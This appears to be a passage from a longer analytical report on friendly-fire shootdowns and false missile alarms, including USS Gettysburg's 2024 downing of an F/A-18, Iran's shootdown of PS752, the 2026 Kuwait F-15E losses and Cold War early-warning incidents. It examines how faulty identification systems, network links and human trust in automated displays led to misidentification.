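Gettysburg had the more modern network, including CEC and Link 16. On the night of 21 December 2024 it was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Truman's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships there for more than a year, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to an American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

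At 2325 Zulu on 21 December, Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18 that was approaching the carrier to land. The first published reports gave the date as 22 December because it was already 2.25 a.m. in Yemen. Marine Corps Times gives the time as 2325 to 2326 Zulu, from the Navy's investigation, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the shot shortly before 2 a.m. local time.

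The jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers later picked them up. A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

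The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. A returning jet, like such a missile, flies low towards the carrier at a similar speed. Each jet should have identified itself in several ways, but most of them failed.

### A watch that did not know IFF was failing

Investigators found that Gettysburg's IFF had broken down repeatedly during the deployment. It showed out-of-date replies, failed to display the newest encrypted replies, and did not match replies to CEC's tracks. Link 16 was also unreliable. According to Marine Corps Times, it failed at about 6 that evening and came back just after 9. If those are Zulu times, like the others in the newspaper's account, the link had been working again for about two hours when the ship fired.

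A new watch had taken over while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch team did not know about the IFF fault and saw the jets as unknown contacts. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

That belief changes what a missing reply means. Suppose, with invented figures, that a friendly jet fails to answer a working IFF system 2% of the time and that a missile never answers. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the odds that a track is a missile start at 1 to 20, silence raises the probability from about 5% to 71%. If IFF is broken and shows no reply from anybody, silence is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at about 5%. The crew sees the same screen in both cases, so it can choose the right probability only if somebody has told it about the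 fault.

According to Marine Corps Times, observers on Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. In the invented example, a crew with that belief might start from even odds instead of 1 to 20, and silence would then raise the probability to 98%.

This was misplaced trust in automation, but it doesn't fit the usual definition of a commission error, because the computer's "unknown" label was not advice to fire. The crew appears to have treated the lack of a friendly label as information about the aircraft, when it was only a symptom of the fault. It is unclear from the press accounts how the label then went from "unknown" to "missile", or whether a person or the computer changed it.

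Other sources of evidence were weaker than usual at the time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and it restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The investigation nevertheless concluded that "multiple data points" still showed that the jets were friendly.

### Whether CEC was down

Writers disagree about whether CEC was working that night. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post written before the investigation came out, claims that CEC was down, that the ship had failed to report it, and that a working CEC would have prevented the mistake.

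The investigation, as TWZ quotes it, describes a less complete failure of CEC. Members of the watch spoke of "IFF not correlating with CEC", which makes sense only if CEC was producing tracks at the time and the IFF replies were failing to attach to them. A later passage lists what appears to be CEC among the ship's deficient systems. "Degraded" therefore better describes CEC over the deployment as a whole. However, the list of faults covers weeks and does not rule out a complete failure of CEC at 2325.

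The blog's claim that CEC would have prevented the shootdown is also too strong. CEC could have given Gettysburg an IFF reply that another ship received. But if the fault lay in matching replies to tracks, the cruiser could have received the friendly reply and still not shown it beside the right aircraft. In 2003, the E-3's friendly identification failed to reach the right Patriot track in much the same way.

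### Almost five minutes without an order

Other screens in the strike group showed the jets as friendly. At 2325 the group's staff lawyer noticed blue markings, the colour for friendly forces, on a track previously labelled as a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

The battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, took almost five minutes to order a stop. By then both missiles had long since finished their flights. The two shots came within about a minute of each other, so an immediate order might have prevented the second, although it would probably have come too late to save the first jet. TWZ reports that some calls to cease fire went out but that people ignored or did not hear them.

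The network had partly worked, because it had shown the correct identification to people outside the cruiser. But the person who noticed the blue markings was a lawyer, and the information still had to reach somebody with the authority to stop the shot, and then Gettysburg.

The crews of the cruiser and the carrier were also not used to working together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence, but its crew took no part in planning that day's attack, and the plan for defending the returning aircraft did not reach every unit. When commanders switched some of the strike jets to hunting drones and missiles, Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to say he was worried.

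### Two verdicts on two captains

The military reached opposite conclusions about the two captains. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all supported Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe wrote that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". A memorandum attached to Fogarty's report shows that the Defense Secretary also told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of another person, whose name the Pentagon removed.

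The Gettysburg investigation condemned the captain's decision in nearly the same words, calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", according to TWZ. (Task & Purpose quotes "reasonable" instead of "responsible".) The captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it.

The verdicts on the two captains differ largely because they were judged by different standards. Crowe judged Rogers by what he believed when he fired. The later investigators judged Gettysburg's captain by the "totality of information available" to him, and held that he could have understood and dealt with the faults in his equipment and the gaps in his crew's skills. Rogers would have done badly by that standard, because the right altitude was on a console next to him. Gettysburg's captain might have escaped blame under Crowe's standard, since he believed that missiles were approaching his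 ships during a real attack.

The later standard is more useful for preventing accidents, because it has investigators examine why the captain believed something false. It is also harsher on one person, even though the investigators said that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

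It is unclear whether the captain, Justin Hodges, lost his post over the shootdown. TWZ and Marine Corps Times write that he was relieved in January 2025, which readers may take to mean that he was dismissed. But the Navy also uses "relieves" when a new captain takes over routinely, and the Washington Times reports that Hodges left after a standard two-year tour. The published investigation omits his name and any punishments.

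### Whether the software mattered more

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. It does not mention equipment.

But on the day of the release, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and the Navy had found several faults in the Aegis software that added risk. If that is right, the Navy had sent other crews into combat with a similar weakness, and replacing one captain would not have removed the danger to other pilots.

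A fault that many ships share can't by itself explain why Gettysburg was the one that fired. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and the accounts describe no other such shootdown. Something particular to the ship or the night must have contributed, and the new watch, the poor integration with the carrier and the reduced radar coverage are good candidates. The Navy may still prevent more accidents by repairing the shared fault, because watches will always change and ships will always leave and rejoin their groups, and those events are much less dangerous when IFF works.

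The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting the Aegis deficiencies. It has also started 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending its report to dozens of units and commands. The officers said the software repairs were still under way in December 2025, and gave no figures for how often IFF now fails or how often crews notice when it does.

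Retraining can reduce the danger in the meantime if it teaches crews to tell the next watch about equipment faults. A crew member who hears that IFF is unreliable will treat a missing reply with more caution, and the warning takes only one sentence. It will be harder to establish whether the repaired software works with CEC in realistic conditions until the Navy finishes testing CEC on Aegis ships.

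## Flight PS752 in 2020 and three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026

Vincennes and Gettysburg could both exchange tracks with other ships when they fired. The Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard, apparently could not get a message through to its own command centre. The case helps to test whether a crew with too little connection to a network is any safer than one with too much. Kuwaiti forces' mistaken shooting down of three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 may be a second test, but far less public evidence is available about it.

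### Four errors before the launch

At about 2 a.m. Tehran time, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, to retaliate for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Expecting a counter-attack, Iran had placed mobile air defence units around Tehran, but it kept the city's international airport open. One was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars, short-range missiles and a crew of three or four.

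PS752 took off at 6:12 a.m., and the Tor fired at it less than three minutes later. Iran denied this for three days before admitting it. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) describes a chain of four errors. The crew did not realign the Tor's system with north after moving it. The operator's message about an approaching target never reached the command centre. The operator then judged the target to be a threat, and he fired without permission, although the rules forbade a unit that had lost contact from firing. According to the Iranian investigators, the airliner would have been safe if any one of the four errors had not happened.

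Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, set up its own team of officials with access to classified intelligence. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the team accepts much of Iran's sequence of events but rejects the idea that one operator's mistakes explain the shootdown.

### How a heading error changes where an aircraft comes from

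A radar measures an object's direction relative to the vehicle that carries it. To turn this into a compass bearing, the computer has to know which way the vehicle is facing. If that setting is 107 degrees out, so is every bearing and every course on the screen:

shown direction = true direction + 107° (minus 360° if the total is more than 360°)

| | True | Shown on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the airliner from the Tor | 143°, south-east | 250°, west-south-west |
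| Course of the airliner | 309°, north-west | 56°, north-east |

The Iranian text gives the false course as 52°, but Janes, the defence publisher, noticed that the accompanying map gives 56°, which matches the sum. Iran's final report in March 2021 revised the error to 105°. Neither difference would have changed the operator's conclusion.

The airliner really was approaching the Tor, so the error did not create that impression. PS752 was to the south-east, at 143°, and its course was only 14 degrees off the 323° that would have taken it directly overhead. The error rotated the whole picture, so the course was also 14 degrees off on the screen, and every distance, speed and altitude was unchanged.

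The airliner was flying away from an international airport, but on the screen it appeared to be coming from the direction of Iraq, from which the crew would have expected an American attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a track being a cruise missile that night were 1 to 10,000 if it came from the airport and 1 to 5 if it came from Iraq, and that the rest of the evidence multiplied the odds by five in both cases. The probability of a missile would then be 0.05% for the track from the airport and 50% for the track from Iraq.

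The same error can make a safeguard misleading. Experts consulted by the Canadian team said that some militaries mark civilian air lanes on their radar screens. If the Tor's crew had marked the lanes using compass bearings, the airliner would have appeared far outside its lane.

The altitude and speed readings should still have been right, so the aircraft should have looked like a climbing airliner. Global Affairs Canada is inconsistent about how much this would have helped, stating in one place that a Tor in good condition should let its operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile, and in another that the system can't easily do so by itself. The main screen of such a radar typically shows an unidentified object only as an icon, and the team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude. The operator may have ignored the climb, as people on Vincennes did, or been unable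 to see it clearly.

IFF may also have been no help, even if it was working properly. Civilian radar received the airliner's transponder signals until the first missile exploded, but Russian military IFF may query aircraft on a radio band that civilian transponders don't respond to. If so, a missing reply would be no evidence of a threat, as on Gettysburg. The Canadian team could not establish whether this Tor had IFF.

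### What remains in dispute

Only Iran has had full access to the crew, the equipment and the wreckage, and bulldozers were clearing the crash site within hours. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls Iran's explanation plausible but points out that Iran has provided no evidence for it. The Canadian forensic team, drawing partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check, reached a separate judgement on each step:

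| Question | Iran's account | Canadian team's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Tor misaligned? | Yes, after a 100-metre move at 4:54 a.m. | Likely, but so short a move would not normally cause it |
| Was its radar on when earlier flights left? | No, it was on standby until 6:07 | Probably on, given the high alert |
| Did the operator call his command centre? | Yes, but the message did not get through | Unconfirmed |
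| Did he have permission to fire? | No | Nothing contradicts this |

The disagreement about when the radar was on standby matters most. The last departure before PS752 was at 5:39. If the radar was on standby until 6:07, PS752 was the first flight from the airport to appear on the misaligned screen, and nobody had an earlier chance to notice the mistake. If the radar was on from 4:54, four other airliners would have appeared to come from Iraq, and the crew let all four pass.

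The Canadian team takes the second view and concludes that the command centre very likely missed several chances to find the error. Neither side explains why the operator fired at the fifth airliner and not at the first four. Perhaps he asked about each one and the command centre told him it was civilian. If so, the network was preventing his mistakes until it failed. Iran could settle the question by releasing the Tor's recordings.

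Iran's claims about timing are also inconsistent. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By the official timeline, the operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the target and 20 seconds after trying to report it. He was still under time pressure if he believed it was a cruise missile, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second would cross the Tor's range of 12 to 16 km in 40 to 53 seconds.

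He also had chances to stop the attack after firing. The first missile took about 18 seconds to reach the airliner, and the Canadian team's experts thought that an operator could probably prevent a hit by cutting the radar guidance. Instead, he saw the target continue on its path and fired a second missile 12 seconds after the first exploded.

In May 2021 the Ontario Superior Court ruled, in a civil suit by victims' relatives, that the attack on PS752 was more likely than not intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, so the court heard only one side. A month later the Canadian forensic team reported no evidence of a planned attack and concluded that the operator probably took the airliner for a hostile target. The team's conclusion about intent deserves more weight than the court's, because the team had seen secret intelligence and worked for a government that was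 blaming Iran in the strongest terms. An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and gave the Tor's commander the longest sentence. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice the same year, but that case is about Iran's duty to prevent and prosecute such attacks and may never establish what the operator saw.

### Warnings that arrived and a question that did not

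According to Hajizadeh, Iran's air defence network reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit. The United States launched none. If his account is right, the Tor's crew received false warnings over the network and then could not get their question through it to the command centre.

Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the message. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the radio channels or the people answering them were overloaded. It also pointed out that an overload should have affected other launchers, and Iran has not reported that it did.

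A network can easily become overloaded because one message can warn every crew, but each crew's question needs its own answer. If the crews of ten launchers each ask about one track and an officer needs 20 seconds for each check, the last crew waits 200 seconds, compared with the 20 seconds that the operator near Tehran waited.

Iran's military had information that could have saved the airliner. From about 4 a.m. it had to approve every departure so that air defence units would not mistake an airliner for a threat. Its coordination centre approved PS752 about 18 minutes before take-off. Nobody outside Iran knows whether that approval, or any civilian flight data, reached the Tor. American regulators had warned their own airlines about the danger of misidentification at 3:40 a.m., but did not send the notice to Ukraine.

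A data link alone might not have solved the problem. At a range of 10 km, a 107-degree error puts an aircraft's plotted position about 16 km from its true one. Software that merges tracks only when they are close together would have shown the correctly labelled airliner in the south-east and a separate unknown object in the south-west. Other crews might then have seen a threat that did not exist.

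To find the error, a person or a computer would have to notice that the Tor was reporting nothing where the airliner was. The command centre could have made this comparison with a single known airliner hours earlier, when nobody was about to fire. The radars in the 1999 American exercise were misaligned by a fraction of a degree, which is much harder to spot.

Bode and Watts use PS752 as one of four cases in their argument that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. Iran's account fits that argument poorly, because in it the operator classified the target himself and fired against the rules. It fits better with one of their conditions for meaningful human control, that operators must understand the situation around them, because he had the power to decide but misunderstood what was in the sky.

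### Three fighters over Kuwait

US Central Command announced that three F-15Es supporting Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, had gone down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March 2026 (7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait). Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to the statement reproduced in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait took responsibility, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026).

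The Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles, one at each jet, though many people had assumed that a ground missile battery was responsible. The Journal's three sources knew the inquiry's first findings, but Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify the account. Central Command declined to comment during the investigation. Its phrase "air defences" could cover a fighter as well as a battery, so its account doesn't contradict the Journal's.

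Shortly before the shootdown, an Iranian drone had got through Kuwait's defences and killed six American soldiers at a port. The newspaper's source said Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar showed the F-15Es flying towards them.

No official explanation seems to have been published yet. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described the event as Kuwaiti friendly fire. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service attributes three of the campaign's four F-15E losses to friendly fire. The article adds that specialists who examined images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, but that the reasons for the misidentification remain unclear.

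If the newspaper is right, one pilot's mistake caused all three friendly-fire losses, so "three out of four" is weak evidence that friendly fire is the main danger to these aircraft. A pilot who decides that one jet in a group is hostile will probably think the same of the others. The share is also high because Iran shot down so few F-15Es.

If a fighter pilot fired on the three F-15Es over Kuwait, the case is evidence about haste and how allies share aircraft identifications, not about automated missile batteries, so it does not belong with the Patriot and Aegis cases.

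### Whether less connection would have been safer

The heading error near Tehran began in one vehicle, and there is no sign that it spread to other launchers. Isolation may have kept it from spreading, but that one launcher still shot down an airliner. The isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also lacked outside information that might have exposed its mistake. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that networks are the main source of danger and that crews would be safer working alone.

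Neither incident shows that a working connection would have saved the aircraft. If the Tor operator's message had got through, he would have described an object coming from Iraq towards Tehran. A command centre that relied on his description might well have approved the shot, as Vincennes's headquarters did in 1988. To correct him, it would have had to compare his report with its own radar picture and the list of departures.

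The Kuwaiti case could support either claim about networks, depending on who first called the F-15Es hostile. If a ground controller did so and passed the label to the pilot, the network spread the mistake. If the pilot decided alone, without access to American tracks or a working IFF reply, the problem was too little networking. Press accounts mention that Kuwaiti radar detected the jets but do not make clear whose radar it was. Investigators could determine who first called the jets hostile from the radio recordings and the data link messages the F/A-18 received before its first shot.

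## When an error widens a conflict: false alarms, outcomes and war games

Aircraft were misidentified and shot down over Tehran and Kuwait, but these errors did not bring another country into a war. Inadvertent escalation, a widening of conflict that no side intended, could begin when an air defence crew shoots down an aircraft from a country outside the fighting and that country hits back, or when a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening and the government retaliates. It could also begin with a defensive act, such as launching an interceptor or sending command aircraft into the air for safety, that the other side mistakes for an attack.

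Most of the evidence on false reports of attack comes from nuclear early-warning systems, whose records governments have partly declassified. Their operators can't fire anything themselves, but like air defence crews, they have minutes to decide whether to believe a screen that combines data from distant sensors.

### The training scenario of November 1979

In the American warning system, satellites detected the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this pairing a critical design feature because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical effects, so data from one can be used to check the other.

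NORAD, the US-Canadian command, analysed all the data and sent its results to three other command posts. These were at the Pentagon, at a reserve site in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, so duty officers could compare NORAD's summary with the sensor data.

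On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a computer test appeared on NORAD's live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report attached to a White House memo, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The false warning went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that it was a simulation. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds, and a conference of the command posts rejected the warning in under six minutes.

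According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters still took off in response to the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

The archive also reprints a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary. In it, Colonel William Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

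Gates heard this second-hand, and he may have confused two incidents. The archive dates the call to November 1979, but the figures look more like those of the false alarm in June 1980, which did happen in the middle of the night.

The length of the 1979 alarm is also uncertain. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's report, or with NORAD officers' statement to Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start.

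### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the early hours of 3 June from declassified documents:

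| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
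| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a higher-level conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater report that three things persuaded the command posts that the data were wrong: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. The last two clues existed only because the chip failed at random. If it had put the same plausible number on every screen, the posts would have appeared to confirm one another, as the two Patriot batteries did before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. Direct sensor data would then have been the only good reason for doubt.

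NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, so it could not see the mistake in them. When officers at Strategic Air Command phoned to ask about the reported missiles, NORAD could truthfully answer that it had no sign of any.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that when the alarm came, "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented anything irrevocable. They said the higher-level conference was meant to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. According to the 2023 reconstruction, their assessment of how people handled the alarm is far too generous, and the question is why nobody ended it much earlier. Calling the conference also set off a procedure that put the Pacific Command's aircraft in the air, even though NORAD had already judged the warning false.

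Both views fit the evidence if starting an engine and launching a missile are separate decisions. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so he had little judgement to exercise. A low threshold for alerting bombers makes sense because crews can reverse the step in minutes and bombers on the ground have very little time to escape a real attack.

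The rule was harder to defend three days later, when the false missile warnings returned after NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

In 1985 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in such incidents. The forces had started engines and launched aircraft, which supports that description, but the record contains no step towards firing a missile. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences at the command posts in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, which could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the highest level, which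 includes the president.

Missiles launched from submarines left the least time to respond. In October 1979, in another of those four alarms, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off Oregon. Odom got the call at four in the morning and later told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

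### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites appeared to detect several missiles launched from the United States. Tensions were high that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

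Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers that view exaggerated. The alarm apparently went automatically up to the General Staff, as earlier alarms had. Petrov's assessment followed it up the chain. Podvig sees no evidence that the higher command posts were preparing to treat the attack as real.

Petrov's check used the same satellites that had triggered the alarm, not a second kind of sensor. A computer had analysed the satellite data and declared an attack, but operators looking at the satellites' pictures saw no launch. The check worked because the fault was in the software, which a commission later found had misread the signal in difficult lighting. If the satellites had sent a misleading picture, the operators would have seen it too. Petrov also reasoned that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles and that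 the new system was not yet reliable.

Soviet procedure left more room for such doubts than a policy of firing on warning would have. If the leaders had believed the alarm, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. They could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. A false alarm produces no explosions, so under that procedure it should not have led to a launch.

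Podvig describes two other incidents in which people received official-looking errors. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site, without telling his superiors, ran a training simulation of an attack from China to impress a visiting party official. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake, which suggests that their officers were not following the machine blindly.

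### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The rocket that alarmed Russia on 25 January 1995 was a real one that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much bigger than earlier rockets from the same site. Norway had notified Russia, but the radar operators probably never received the message. Frontline's *a close call* gives the flight time of an American Trident missile from that area to the Russian mainland as 10 minutes.

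Writers disagree about how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that links the president to his commanders, and a former CIA official has called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents such accounts alongside Russian ones, including an officer's recollection that the station soon tracked the rocket heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. Podvig thinks the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army and stopped there. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later, and rates the danger at three out of ten.

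Podvig's version is more convincing because he explains what the Russian system would have done next, and the system was not designed to respond to a single missile. But Russian military writers say that planners feared a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind the radars before a larger attack. This weakens his case, because a lone rocket was not obviously harmless.

The four best-known alarms compare as follows:

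| Alarm | How far the false report went | Time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Command centres in three countries | Rejected in under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 1980 | Two command posts and the bomber crews | First all-clear after 3 minutes, last alert over after 33 | The same, and the posts saw different numbers |
| September 1983 | Apparently the General Staff | Minutes, with no exact public figure | Operators saw no launch in the satellite pictures |
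| January 1995 | The early-warning army, perhaps the president | About 10 minutes if it had been a Trident | Tracking showed the rocket flying away |

### When a defensive act looks like an attack

The Soviet Union could also misread the American alarms. Five days after the November 1979 incident, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting.

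After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response, starting a chain reaction. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. There is no sign that such a chain reaction began. Brezhnev wrote after the story appeared in the newspapers, and according to the National Security Archive, it isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert when it happened.

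On 15 November 2022, a defensive missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów, killing two people, and was briefly mistaken for an attack. Russia was bombarding Ukraine that day, and the Associated Press quoted an American intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Within hours President Biden said the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Polish and NATO leaders said the missile had probably come from Ukraine's air defences. The allies had time to examine the tracking data because nobody had to respond within minutes.

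Interceptors in orbit could make such mistakes more serious. Stein, Lewis and Lair warn that a system with no decision time could fire at a peaceful space launch. The country that owned the rocket would then have to decide whether the shot was an error or the start of a war.

### What followed real shootdowns

Most of the shootdowns in the earlier sections say little about escalation. Patriot crews, USS Gettysburg and the Kuwaiti forces hit their own side's aircraft or an ally's, so no enemy had a reason to retaliate. The more useful cases involve a victim from another side or from outside the conflict, and they include one mistaken attack on a ship:

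| Mistake | What followed |
|---|---|
| A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, 1983 | Protests, sanctions and worse relations, but no military retaliation |
| An Iraqi jet hits the frigate USS Stark, 1987, killing 37 | Iraq apologises, and the United States accepts |
| USS Vincennes shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | Iran complains to the United Nations and later sues; the two governments settle in 1996 |
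| Syria shoots down a Russian Il-20 while firing at Israeli jets, 2018 | Russia blames Israel and sends Syria better air defence missiles |
| Iran shoots down the Ukrainian airliner PS752, 2020 | Protests and lawsuits, but no military retaliation |

Some victims may have been too weak to retaliate. Iran in 1988 was exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq and had lost several vessels to the US Navy in April. Weakness could also explain Ukraine's restraint in 2020. But it cannot explain why the United States did not retaliate after the attack on Stark, or why Russia did not attack Israel in 2018.

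A quick admission may calm the other side, as Iraq's apology in 1987 probably did, but it does not seem to be necessary to prevent a war. For several days the Soviet Union denied shooting down the Korean airliner, and Iran denied responsibility for PS752 for three days, but neither mistake led to war.

Political interest explains more of the cases. In 1987 Washington regarded Iran as the greater threat in the Gulf and didn't want to fight Iraq as well. On the day PS752 crashed, before Iran had admitted shooting it down, President Trump said that Iran appeared to be standing down after its missile attack. The United States and Iran were already looking for a way to end the confrontation. This explanation suggests that a similar mistake could be much more dangerous when one side is looking for a reason to fight. But it is easy to apply in hindsight, because any government that didn't retaliate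 can be said to have had an interest in restraint.

Some consequences were slower or less direct. The firing guidance that American captains received after the attack on Stark probably made the shootdown of the Iranian airliner a year later more likely. That shootdown may have shortened the Iran-Iraq war. Iran accepted a ceasefire two weeks afterwards, and some historians argue that its leaders believed the attack was deliberate and feared that the United States was about to fully enter the war.

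Iran may also have retaliated violently. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Investigators at first suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing in revenge, but a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. If the original suspicion was right, the absence of open retaliation in 1988 does not mean that Iran held back.

Luck is hard to separate from these explanations, especially for nuclear alarms. Suppose a serious false alarm leads to nuclear war 1% of the time in one world and 30% of the time in another. Surviving historians in either world will find that every past alarm ended safely. This selection problem is weaker for shootdowns, because a conventional war would leave plenty of people to record how it started. But they might classify the shootdown only as a cause of that war, and a list of mistaken shootdowns would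 then omit it.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction. The public learned only decades later of another alarm, on 28 May 1980, when false missiles appeared for a few seconds on screens at two command posts. There are probably many more undisclosed alarms that officers quickly dismissed.

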